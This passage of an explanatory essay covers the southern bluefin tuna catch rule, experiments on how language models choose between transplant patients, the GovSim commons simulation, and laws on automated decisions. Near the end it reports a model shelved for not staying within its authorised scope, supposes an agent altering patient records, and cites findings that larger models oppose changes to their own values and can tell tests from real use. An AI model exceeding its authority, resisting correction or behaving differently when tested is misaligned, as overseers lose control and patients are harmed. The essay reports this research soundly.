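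Catch rates on Japanese longlines provide the second kind of evidence. The third is a count of relatives, which skippers cannot easily distort by under-reporting their catch. Scientists compare the DNA of young tuna caught off southern Australia with that of adults landed in Indonesia to find parents and their offspring. They also look for half-siblings among the young. Every fish has two parents, so the more adults there are, the less likely any one of them is to be a parent of a given young fish. By 2025 the scientists had found 119 parent-offspring pairs in 197 million comparisons.

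Hillary, Preece and Davies (2025), scientists at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, calculated the catch for 2027 to 2029 in *Running the Cape Town Procedure for 2025*. The table gives the figures they used. The growth rate in the last row follows from their formula.

| Evidence | Latest value | Value that would leave the catch unchanged | Effect on the catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year-olds, five-year average | 1.83 million | 1 to 2.6 million | None |
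| Catch-rate index, four-year average | 1.99 | 0.45 to 1.42 | +36.1% |
| Growth of the spawning stock, from relatives | About 0.8% a year | 0.1% a year | +0.8% |

The last row works like the simple rule above, with a response factor of 1.25 applied to any growth beyond 0.1 percent. The catch rate index exceeded its upper threshold by 40 percent, and the rule multiplies that excess by 0.9. Together, these adjustments would have raised the catch of 20,647 tonnes by 7,634 tonnes, but the limit on change reduced the increase to 3,000 tonnes, for a total of 23,647 tonnes.

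The rule lowers the catch more when young fish are scarce than it raises the catch when they are plentiful. If their average number were 20 percent below the lower threshold, this part of the rule alone would call for a 28 percent cut, while 20 percent above the upper threshold would bring a rise of less than 5 percent. But the 3,000-tonne limit also applies to cuts, so from 23,647 tonnes the formula could reduce the catch by only about 13 percent in one three-year period, even if the stock were collapsing.

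Anyone with the inputs can repeat this last calculation by hand, but not the calculations of the AI agents that researchers have put in charge of simulated fisheries.

### Trying the rule on simulated oceans

The Commission developed and tested its first rule from 2002 to 2011. Its scientists built a set of computer models, each representing a plausible version of the tuna population and the fishery, with assumptions that ranged from pessimistic to optimistic.

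The computer tracks the true number of tuna in each simulated ocean but gives the rule only imperfect data, like that from real surveys. The rule sets a catch, the simulated fleet takes it, the remaining fish breed, and the cycle repeats until 2035. A tester who ran 2,000 simulations would check the first target by counting how many ended with at least 20 percent of the original stock. If fewer than 1,400 did, the designers would make the rule more cautious and test it again.

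This also shows what happens when the scientists' preferred model is wrong. Suppose boats crowd into the few places where tuna remain, so the catch rate falls by only 2 percent a year while the stock falls by 4 percent. The simple rule would then set a catch of 9,600 tonnes instead of 9,200. A simulation can show whether further cuts would come in time to prevent a collapse.

The tests helped to end the quarrel because members did not have to agree on which model was right, only on a rule that did well enough across the whole range. Hillary, Preece and colleagues (2015), in *A scientific alternative to moratoria for rebuilding depleted international tuna stocks*, call this rule the first comprehensively tested one adopted for an internationally managed tuna stock. For the Cape Town Procedure, CCSBT included plausible illegal and unreported catches in the simulations, so the rule does not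 depend on everyone being honest.

### When people may set the rule aside

Testing covers only the situations that the testers imagined, so every year the Commission's scientists must look for "exceptional circumstances", meaning events or data outside the range in which they tested the rule. Examples include a catch rate that no simulation predicted, missing data, and catches above the limit.

If the scientists find one, they judge how serious it is and advise the Commission, which makes the decision. They may recommend leaving the catch alone while they collect more data, or changing it immediately. If the danger is that the catch is too high, the formula's figure becomes a maximum, and an urgent new assessment determines how far below it to set the catch. The provisions forbid "tinkering" with the catch through small adjustments, which would bring back the old bargaining.

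In 2012, for example, the aerial survey counted very few young tuna. The result was at the edge of the tested range, but simulations had shown that the Bali Procedure could cope with several poor years, so the scientists advised further study and no change. They found exceptional circumstances in other years too, but never advised overriding the catch set by the procedure. Thorough testing may have made most surprises harmless, or experts may find it hard to abandon a rule that took them nine years to develop.

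### The recovery

The Commission's web page, *Bali Procedure (2011-2020)*, says that the stock grew from about 5 percent of its original level in 2010 to about 20 percent in 2020. This exaggerates the improvement because the two figures use different measures. The first is the weight of the spawning fish, and the second is their total reproductive output, which counts older fish for more because they breed more successfully. CCSBT's *Chairman's report of the Thirtieth Meeting of the Extended Scientific Committee* (2025) uses the newer measure throughout, and the 2026 assessment adds the latest figure.

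| Year | Reproductive output, as a share of the unfished level |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 10% |
| 2020 | 20% |
| 2023 | 23% |
| 2026 | 28% |

By this measure the stock had doubled by 2020 and has now nearly tripled. The 2026 figure is uncertain, with a range of 21 to 37 percent. CCSBT also estimates that the stock is at 99 percent of the level that would support the largest sustainable catch, which it puts at about 32,500 tonnes a year.

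At its 2026 annual meeting, the Commission accepted the formula's catch of 23,647 tonnes for 2027 to 2029. According to CCSBT, the stock should now reach the 30 percent target by 2028, seven years early.

### Would the tuna have recovered anyway?

The stock reached its lowest point in 2009, two years before the Commission adopted the formula. Negotiators had already cut the catch to 9,449 tonnes by then, and the scientists' corrections for unreported catches end in 2005. Both changes would have helped the tuna whatever happened next. Since its adoption, the formula has let the catch grow without stopping the recovery.

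Pacific bluefin, a related species, recovered without such a formula. Mynavi News' *【 農林水産省 】クロマグロの大型魚枠が増加 韓国、台湾と配分交渉へ* (2026) reports that the Pacific stock grew from 12,000 tonnes in 2010 to 144,000 in 2022 under strict catch limits that governments negotiated. The two species may not rebuild at the same speed, but the comparison shows that a formula is not essential. ISSF, a tuna conservation foundation, describes a 2016 study which found that overfished tuna stocks rebuild fastest under total catch limits, a result that would also apply to negotiated limits.

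The formula's clearest advantage is political. Members of the southern bluefin Commission still negotiate how to divide the catch, but they no longer have to fight over the total at the same time. The countries that fish for Pacific bluefin, by contrast, were close to agreeing on a larger quota in July 2026 when Mexico suddenly objected. Japan had to win Mexico over in separate talks before they could reach an agreement in August. That agreement also introduced automatic calculation of future quotas, according to *Le quota de pêche du thon rouge du Pacifique va augmenter*, a Jiji Press report.

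The rule has also been easy for them to obey, because it has raised their allowed catch to two and a half times what it was in 2011. Their obedience is therefore little evidence of whether they would accept a deep cut.

### Weak data behind the latest increase

The catch-rate index accounts for nearly all of the latest increase, and it is the input that scientists trust least. Preece, Davies and Hillary (2025), in *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances*, report that its value for 2024 was the highest since the series began in 1969. Japanese vessels now fish in fewer places, so a statistical model has to estimate the catch rate everywhere else. For 2022 to 2024, it predicted high rates in areas where nobody had fished.

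The index also rose because vessels landed more four-year-olds. There may be more of these fish, or crews with bigger quotas may be keeping small fish they used to release. If crews are keeping more small fish, a bigger quota could raise the index, which would then justify another increase under the rule.

If the index had stayed within its neutral range, the formula would have raised the catch by about 174 tonnes instead of 3,000. The limit on change gives some protection against error, because the four-year average could have been almost 18 percent lower without changing the result. The scientists classed the still high 2025 catch rate as an exceptional circumstance, but kept their advice because the trend was upwards and they considered the risk to the stock low. That is reasonable if the index exaggerates a real increase. The 2026 assessment supports this view, but it is not fully independent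 because catch rates are among the data used in assessments.

Better counts of young fish would help settle the question, but in 2024 the Commission cut the money for them. As a result, there will be no estimate for the fish that were two years old in 2026, according to *Impacts of changes to the gene-tagging program* (Preece, Davies and colleagues, 2025). An earlier survey paused in the late 1990s, and the gap coincided with the worst years on record for young tuna. Simulations in 2015 had shown that, if few young fish survive, a rule without data on them would probably delay the recovery and reduce average catches.

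The scientists declared the budget cut an exceptional circumstance and strongly recommended restoring the programme. If the cut becomes permanent, they want to design and test a new rule. A review in 2027 will cover how much data the members are willing to pay for. The members can therefore weaken the formula by not funding the measurements, even if they never reject its results.

### What would be missing if the population were human

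The Commission's members disagreed about the science, but they all wanted a stock they could keep fishing, so they could agree on a single target, first 20 percent and then 30. The formula leaves out seabirds, which longline fishing harms, and in 2026 the Commission made its proposed extra protections for them voluntary at first. People have no agreed target for the human population. Song Jian's group wanted 700 million people in China, and Arrhenius's theorems suggest that no formula for choosing such a number will satisfy everyone.

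A birth policy would also be harder to test. The scientists had to include cheating by fishing crews in their simulations, but the tuna themselves do not react to the quota. Simulations of a birth policy would have to include millions of families reacting to the rule, some of them by hiding children, as Chinese villagers did.

Slow change protects a fish stock because a mistake in one period can be corrected in the next. Cutting the tuna catch by 13 percent means each fleet lands somewhat less, but cutting births by the same amount means some couples have no child or one fewer than they wanted, and a later correction may come too late for them. The formula also doesn't determine which tuna die, whereas the liver score and the kidney ranking are used to choose between patients, each of whom is owed a reason.

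The governments bound by the tuna rule helped write it, and their own scientists can check it. Families in Telangana had no part in designing the software that cut off their rations, and the state would not let outsiders examine it.

The plan for departing from the formula is the easiest part to copy. China set no date for reviewing its one-child limit. The British liver scheme had a monitoring committee, but correcting the score for cancer took almost three years. Its designers could have stated in advance what share of livers they expected each group of patients to receive, how far the actual share could differ before a review began, and which rule would apply during the review.

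## What present AI models do when given these choices

The tuna formula and the transplant scores follow only the rules their designers wrote down. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from huge amounts of text, and nobody writes down how it should weigh one patient against another. Researchers have to ask it or watch what it does to find out how it makes that choice.

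Researchers have asked models to choose between patients and have let them run simulated fisheries. Models change quickly, so a result from 2024 may be weak evidence of how a model released in 2026 behaves.

### One kidney and two patients

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on the same choices that earlier researchers had put to people. In the first experiment, each model had to choose which of two patients would get a kidney, knowing only their ages, how much they drank before their diagnosis and how many family members depended on them. The patients differed in a single respect in nine of the 14 pairs, and in two or more in the other five. Each model went through the whole set 60 times.

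When patients differed only in age or only in drinking, the models generally agreed with most people, who favoured the younger patient and the lighter drinker. The models disagreed with people about dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, tended to favour the patient with fewer dependents.

The models also disagreed with each other. One choice was between a 32-year-old with two dependents and an 18-year-old with none, neither of whom drank. GPT-4o gave the kidney to the 18-year-old every time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash gave it to the 32-year-old 97 percent of the time. A hospital that chose between these models would in effect be choosing a policy on patients with dependents, probably without knowing it.

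People disagree about such cases too, but a survey reveals their disagreement. Across the 14 pairs, 17 percent of people's answers went against the majority. Models went against their own usual choices less often, from 0.2 percent of the time (Llama 3.3 70B) to 6 percent (Claude 3.5 Haiku). This consistency is partly useful, since a national ranking should treat identical patients alike. But a doctor who asks a model once and gets a firm answer can't tell that a sixth of people would have chosen the other patient.

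To see how the models weigh different considerations, the researchers invented eight patients, one for each combination of two ages (30 and 70), two drinking habits (one drink a month and five a day) and two states of health (no other major problems, and skin cancer in remission). They compared each patient with every other. The 289 human participants usually put age ahead of drinking, but they might still choose the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Many models put drinking first. Some based almost every choice on a single fact. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 consistently chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker.

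These priorities depended on how the questions were presented. The models had answered all the questions in one long conversation, as the human participants had answered them in one sitting. When the researchers asked each question in a fresh conversation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped putting drinking ahead of age and always favoured the younger patient. In the first experiment, swapping the order of the two patients changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's choice in five of the 14 pairs, but changed none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A hospital that tested a model in one format and used it in another could therefore end up applying different priorities from the ones it had tested.

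Another experiment separated easy cases from ones known to divide people. In the easy cases, one patient had the advantage on every count, and the models nearly always agreed with people. In several of the contested cases, most models chose the patient whom most people had rejected. The models gave more weight to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours they would work after the transplant. People gave more weight to how long a patient had waited, which is also the largest factor in the American ranking for most kidneys. A developer who tested a model only on easy cases could therefore overstate how closely it agrees with people.

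A repeat of the first experiment added a third option, flipping a coin. People used it across most of the pairs, but the models hardly ever did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most often, though still much less than people. Changing the third option to "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" did not make the models use it much more. This matters for oversight because people have no reason to recheck a close case if the system never reports that it was close.

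### Training a model to choose as people do

Dickerson and colleagues had decisions from 132 people, each of whom had judged 40 pairs of patients. They fine-tuned four smaller open models, which means training them further on a small set of examples, in this case 30 decisions from each person. They then tested how well the models predicted each person's other ten decisions. Qwen 3 14B improved the most. The table compares it with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that the researchers fitted to the same data.

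| Share of people's decisions predicted correctly | Must choose a patient | May flip a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B before fine-tuning | 58% | 45% |
| Qwen 3 14B after fine-tuning | 77% | 66% |
| Decision tree | 78% | 64% |

A decision tree copied people's choices between patients about as well as a language model with 14 billion parameters. A person can read the tree and see why it chose one patient over another, which nobody can do with the language model. For this task, with three facts about each patient, the language model seems to offer no advantage that would make up for being harder to check.

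None of the four models flipped a coin before fine-tuning. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60 percent of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped.

Someone also has to decide whose choices the model should copy. The people in these studies came mainly from Western, educated populations, and patients elsewhere might rank age or family differently.

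### Blame without consequences

Newer models behave differently when the question is whether patients brought an illness on themselves. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, most released in 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering.

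The model can give a kidney to either of two patients who need it or leave the decision to chance. One patient has no history of harming their own health. The other drank heavily, took drugs or smoked, and has since stopped. In related cases, the researchers asked how responsible the second patient was for the habit, the disease and missing out on the kidney.

People and models held the patient with the habit almost equally responsible for it, with average ratings of 4.42 and 4.43 on a scale from 1 to 5. But 67.6 percent of people gave the kidney to the patient without the habit, whereas the models chose at random in 82.6 percent of trials. The models also rated deciding by the patient's behaviour as more unfair than people did, averaging 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9.

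Extended reasoning did not bring the models closer to people's decisions. With it, most models rated the patient as more responsible, but the share of random choices also rose from 81.5 to 88 percent. The researchers read the reasoning that models had written before choosing at random. In most cases where a model had rated the patient highly responsible, the written reasoning mentioned that responsibility but set it aside for fairness or equal treatment. Written reasoning may not show what produced an answer, but here it is consistent with the ratings.

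This seems to contradict the earlier finding that models rarely flip a coin. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference to the cases. In the earlier study the patients differed in age, health or family, which gave the models something to decide by. In the later one they differed only in past behaviour, and the researchers had made the medical effects of that behaviour equal. Wording does not explain the difference, since changing "decide randomly" to "flip a coin" for five of the models reduced the share of random choices only from 79 to 74 percent. The researchers' explanation is plausible, but only Llama 3.3 70B appeared in both studies, so part of the difference could come from the newer models. Running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on the older cases would help to settle this.

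Some new models didn't follow the pattern. Llama 4 Scout almost always gave the kidney to the patient without the habit and never chose at random. GPT-5.4 mini came closest to people overall, but about a fifth of the time it gave the kidney to the patient *with* the habit, a choice only 3 percent of people made.

The models were also much more lenient towards patients who could not have known the risk. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated a patient's responsibility for kidney failure at 5.07 if the patient knew the danger and 2.08 if the patient had no easy way to learn of it. People's average rating changed by no more than 0.41. The models' position is easier to defend in principle than to apply, because a hospital would have to establish what a patient knew about smoking decades ago, and patients would soon learn which answer helped them.

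The models aren't obviously wrong. Nearly a third of people also chose at random, and a majority in a survey can be wrong about who deserves a kidney. The American kidney ranking does not factor in whether patients caused their own disease. One practical danger is that a doctor whose assessment of a patient's responsibility matches the model's may expect its recommendation to follow from that assessment. It usually won't, and the hospital will have adopted a principle of equal chances that none of its staff chose.

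### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tried to measure a model's whole scale of values instead of comparing its separate choices with people's. They reported that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They also reported that it ranked lives in Pakistan above those in China, and lives in China above those in the United States.

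The method starts with a forced choice. The researchers describe two outcomes, ask which the model would prefer, and tell it to reply only with "A" or "B". They put each question to the model ten times and also swap the order of the outcomes, because the model does not always give the same answer. They then assume that the utility of an outcome, meaning how much the model values it, varies from one answer to the next around an average μ with a spread σ. The chance of choosing x over y is:

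P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Φ turns the gap between two averages into a probability. If the gap is zero, the model chooses each outcome half the time. If the gap equals the combined spread in the denominator, the model chooses the outcome with the higher average 84 percent of the time. If the gap is twice that spread, it chooses that outcome about 98 percent of the time.

To compare different numbers of lives, the researchers fit a curve for each country:

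U(N) = a ln N + b

Here N is the number of lives, and a and b are numbers estimated for that country. Because utility depends on the logarithm of N, every tenfold increase in N adds the same utility, so going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much as going from 1 to 10.

The following percentages are invented to show how an exchange rate comes out of such choices. The combined spread is always 1.

| Choice | How often the model picks the first | Gap in utility |
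|---|---|---|
| 1 life in Japan, or 1 in the United States | 84% | 1 |
| 100 lives in the United States, or 1 in the United States | 98% | 2 |

The second row shows that multiplying American lives by 100 adds 2 to the utility, so multiplying them by ten adds 1 (in the formula, a is 2 ÷ ln 100, or about 0.43). One Japanese life has a utility 1 higher than one American life. Ten American lives therefore have the same utility as one Japanese life, so the exchange rate is ten to one.

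The rate in this example is a prediction that the model would choose ten Americans half the time and one Japanese person half the time. It was never offered that choice. The rate also depends heavily on how the model's choices change with the number of lives. If it picked 100 American lives over one only 93 percent of the time, a gap of 1.5, and its preference for the Japanese life stayed the same, the rate would rise to about 22 to one. A model whose choices respond too little to the number of lives will therefore look more biased between countries than it otherwise would.

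A more basic objection is that the instructions didn't allow the answer that the lives are worth the same. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that GPT-4o again ranked countries on a four-point scale that forced it to lean one way, but consistently valued lives equally when it could choose "neutral". *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depended. They did so in 48 to 100 percent of cases, varying by model.

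Mazeika and colleagues had found that GPT-4o's rankings stayed much the same when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question and relabelled the options. But these tests kept the forced choice, so they don't answer the objection. They show that GPT-4o leans in a stable direction when it must choose, but not that it would act on a preference when it doesn't have to.

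Newer models also give consistent answers when forced to choose. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) applied the method to seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted rankings predicted 94 percent of the choices the researchers held back for testing, and 93 percent of those about countries. The study also reports a gap between such rankings and the models' behaviour, so a consistent ranking is weak evidence of what a model will do.

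This bias could still matter in practice. When one liver suits two patients, a hospital that told a model to name one of them would be forcing a choice, as the researchers did. The hospital could instead let the model answer that the patients have equal claims, and then use a lottery or ask a doctor. The same model might discriminate by nationality when forced to name a patient but treat patients equally when it doesn't have to choose.

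Mazeika and colleagues propose going further and changing the model's values, by training it to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people selected to represent the population. In their experiment, another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulated the citizens. For each question, it voted as six characters whose ages, jobs and incomes were drawn from American census data. Training Llama 3.1 8B on these votes reduced its political bias, even on new questions. The experiment shows that developers can shift a model's stated preferences towards a target. Because no actual citizens took part, it leaves open how developers should obtain a target that the public would recognise as its own.

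### Five agents sharing a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation that tests whether AI agents can limit their use of a resource month after month so that it lasts. In the fishery version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch. The simulation then makes every catch public, and the agents discuss what to do next. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but the stock collapses if fewer than five tons remain. A run succeeds if the fish last 12 months.

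If each agent takes ten tons, 50 tons remain and double to 100, so the group can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely. Catching even slightly more ruins the fishery, as the next table shows.

| Catch per agent each month | Fish at the start of months 1, 2, 3 and 4 (tons) | What happens | Total catch over 12 months (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tons | 100, 100, 100, 100 | The stock lasts | 600 |
| 11 tons | 100, 90, 70, 30 | Gone in month 4 | 195 |
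| 12 tons | 100, 80, 40, 0 | Gone in month 3 | 160 |

The researchers also built two scenarios with the same arithmetic, one about sheep on a shared pasture and one about factories polluting a river. They ran each of the three scenarios five times, for 15 runs per model.

| Model (all from 2024 or earlier) | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 9.3 |
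| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 110B | 3 of 15 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 |
| Eight other models | None | 1.0 to 1.8 |

Talking helped the agents conserve the resource. When the researchers prevented the four best models from communicating, their agents overused it by 22 percent. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a fifth joined them with instructions to maximise its own profit. The share of successful runs fell from 53 to 33 percent, although in some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

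The researchers then tried the idea, from moral philosophy, of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. They added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. On average, the resource lasted four months longer. But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable amount, which they would otherwise have had to calculate, so the improvement may be due as much to having that number as to moral reasoning.

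Other results suggest an arithmetic explanation. When asked to choose a catch on their own, with no group involved, even the best models chose a sustainable amount at most 30 percent of the time. Models that were better at calculating the sustainable amount also kept the resource going longer. A further experiment could give some agents only the sustainable amount and others only the question about everybody doing the same.

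These survival rates come from models that are now more than two years old, so they are poor evidence of what current models would do. Researchers still use the test. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) revisited the original experiments a year later, and *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) examined whether agents in a GovSim commons can govern themselves when the commons is failing.

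GovSim doesn't test the problems that made southern bluefin tuna hard to manage. Its agents know how fast the fish multiply and how much everyone caught, whereas the tuna commission faced disputed science and hidden catches. An agent could learn to take ten tons a month from the lake, and get a perfect score, without learning to deal with false reports.

### A learned rule that people could follow

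In GovSim, the agents fish. A machine in charge of a resource would instead divide it among people, who might or might not cooperate. Koster and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, using a game in which a manager divides a shared pool among several players. Each player decides how much of their share to return, and what they return grows and refills the pool. If they keep too much, there is less to share in later rounds.

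The manager was a neural network but not a language model. The researchers first trained simulated players to behave as people had in the game. Through trial and error with these players, the network then learned which way of dividing the pool gave them the largest total return. With real players, it produced a larger total and a more equal division than the simpler rules the researchers compared it with. It was more generous when the pool was full, and it temporarily gave less to players who had returned little.

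The researchers studied what the network did and wrote a simpler rule that behaved similarly. They could explain this rule, and players preferred it to the network. This suggests that people could use machine learning without leaving it in charge, by having a network find a good policy and then turning that policy into a rule everyone can read. This may not work for harder problems, where no short rule performs nearly as well as the network. The players also had only a game's winnings at stake and could leave when it ended, unlike a family that depends on its ration card.

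### From answers to authority

The kidney and nationality experiments record only models' answers. They can reveal preferences that nobody intended, but no patient's treatment depended on the answers, and small changes in format altered some of them. GovSim tests more than this, because its agents face the results of their earlier choices. But they can only talk to each other and choose how much to catch, so GovSim cannot show whether an agent with wider powers would stay within limits set by people.

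Unlike a transplant score, an agent that can send instructions, change records or spend money could exceed its authority. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The tests did not involve organs, food or births, but the same failure would matter in decisions about any of them. For example, an agent assigned to rank patients might also alter their records in an attempt to improve the result.

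OpenAI found the problem before releasing the model publicly, which is some evidence that such tests work. The problem is also evidence that a leading developer could build a highly capable model without being able to make it keep to its instructions.

Reliability is a demanding standard for a system that makes decisions about a whole population. If an agent kept to its instructions for 99.9 percent of India's 192 million ration cards, it would still exceed its authority in 192,000 cases. Those cases might share a cause, such as an ambiguous instruction that the agent misread the same way each time.

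Surveys of models can't settle whether they would accept correction. Mazeika and colleagues found, again from answers of "A" or "B", that larger models were more opposed to outcomes in which their own values would change. This resembles Eckersley's worry about machines that are certain of their goals, but the researchers say it does not show that present models actively resist such changes.

A stronger test would give an agent realistic tools and a copy of a real waiting list, let it work for months without affecting patients, and record every action it took outside its instructions. Good behaviour would be only partly reassuring, because some models can tell a test from real use. The hospital could reduce the risk by enforcing the limits in separate software, so that an agent with permission to rank patients could not change their records.

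## Laws that require a human, and whether human checking works

Separate software can stop an AI agent from altering a patient's records, but it cannot determine whether the agent ranked the patient correctly. Lawmakers mostly rely on people for that, requiring a person to make the final decision or to review it if someone objects. This protects patients only if that person notices the machine's mistakes and is free to correct them.

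### UNESCO's rule on life and death

The broadest rule is in UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021), which states that "as a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". It also calls for "final human determination" when a decision would be hard to reverse, and says humans should always make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment. It adds that people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights, and to put their case to an employee who can correct it.

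A patient could not win a lawsuit with this text alone, because governments are asked to apply it "on a voluntary basis". The words "as a rule" also allow exceptions, which the text does not list. The text does not specify which step in a process counts as the decision. European judges have had to answer that question about loans.

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the decision uses health data, these exceptions apply only with the person's explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest.

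The word "solely" seems to leave an easy loophole, since a company could have an employee sign whatever the computer recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed it in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified only as OQ, after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that only the lenders made decisions.

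The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The European judges held that, in those circumstances, producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22. Otherwise OQ could not have obtained an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not owe her one and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had reached the score. The judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the affected person invokes it, which matters for people who never learn that a computer assessed them.

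By the same reasoning, Article 22 would still apply to a hospital that almost always followed a treatment score, even if a doctor signed the result. The ruling does not settle whether it applies when doctors depart from the score in, say, one case in five.

A second ruling dealt with the explanation itself. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that the customer must be able to understand which personal data the assessment used and how, and that handing over the algorithm is not enough. Telling people how far different data would have changed the result may help. Sarah Meredith got that information by changing her age in the liver calculator.

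A company that claims its method is a trade secret must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. Telangana, by contrast, could refuse to release its matching software because the developer had rights over it.

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The European Union's AI Act adds duties for those who make or use "high-risk" systems. *Essential Services Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists the high-risk uses in essential services, which include deciding who qualifies for public benefits and healthcare, assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance, and prioritising emergency calls and patients.

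This list may miss some of the most serious decisions. A program that ranks patients already accepted for a transplant does not clearly decide who qualifies for healthcare, and one that rejects insurance claims might not count as assessing risk or setting a price. Such programs could still count as high-risk if the law treats them as medical devices, which the Act covers separately. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, or simple formulas in which people wrote every rule, however much harm they do.

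Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The person must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on the maker does not adequately address how the system's design and the setting in which people use it cause the bias. For example, a warning on the screen does little to help an official who has 200 cases to finish by evening.

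These duties were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the rules for the listed uses will now apply from 2 December 2027.

Article 86 is more directly useful to patients. When someone relies on a listed high-risk system to make a decision that seriously affects a person, that person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help people whom Article 22 leaves out. It applies only where no other EU law gives the same right, and its practical effect is likely to be limited, according to a commentary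 published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme.

It is unclear whether people can use this right yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes a postponement that covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so the postponement does not cover it directly. But the article refers to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them are in those postponed sections.

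### Looser rules in Britain and the United States

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, organisations may generally automate significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a change from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

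British law still prohibits automated decisions based on health data in much the same way as European law. A British search for benefit claimants who owned cars would use no health data, so these articles would let a computer cancel their benefits without anyone checking first, provided the safeguards were in place.

The Act treats a decision as fully automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. This is a better test than whether a person signed a form, but ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. Their decisions count as fully automated only if nobody had "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them, so even a 20-second check like those an Israeli officer described would keep a decision out of that category.

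The United States has no general federal law equivalent to Article 22, and its rules depend on who makes the decision. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, sets rules for how federal agencies manage "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people. Agencies must test and monitor it, train its operators, and give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. Officials can waive these requirements, and the memorandum does not regulate private hospitals or insurers.

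Other federal rules cover Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that insure more than half of the people in Medicare, the American health programme for older and disabled people. Before one of these plans refuses treatment as medically unnecessary, a doctor or other suitable professional must review the case. The plan must also consider the patient's own circumstances and cannot rely only on what an algorithm predicts for similar patients.

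### One refusal of treatment under each set of rules

Suppose a 66-year-old woman has heart failure and her doctor recommends an implanted pump. An AI model predicts that she would gain little from it, and she is refused the pump, either without anyone looking at her case or after a doctor spends 30 seconds on it and signs.

| Rules | Nobody looked at her case | A doctor signed after 30 seconds |
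|---|---|---|
| UNESCO | Contrary to the Recommendation, but she cannot enforce it | She should get reasons and a review, but cannot enforce this either |
| European Union | Unlawful without her explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. If lawful, she can get an explanation and a human review | The same if doctors almost always follow the model. Otherwise she may get only an explanation under the AI Act |
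| United Kingdom | Similar exceptions. If lawful, she must be told and can obtain human intervention and contest the refusal | The same unless the doctor's involvement was "meaningful" |
| United States, with a Medicare Advantage plan | Unlawful, because a professional must review the refusal | Lawful only if the plan considered her own circumstances. She can appeal |

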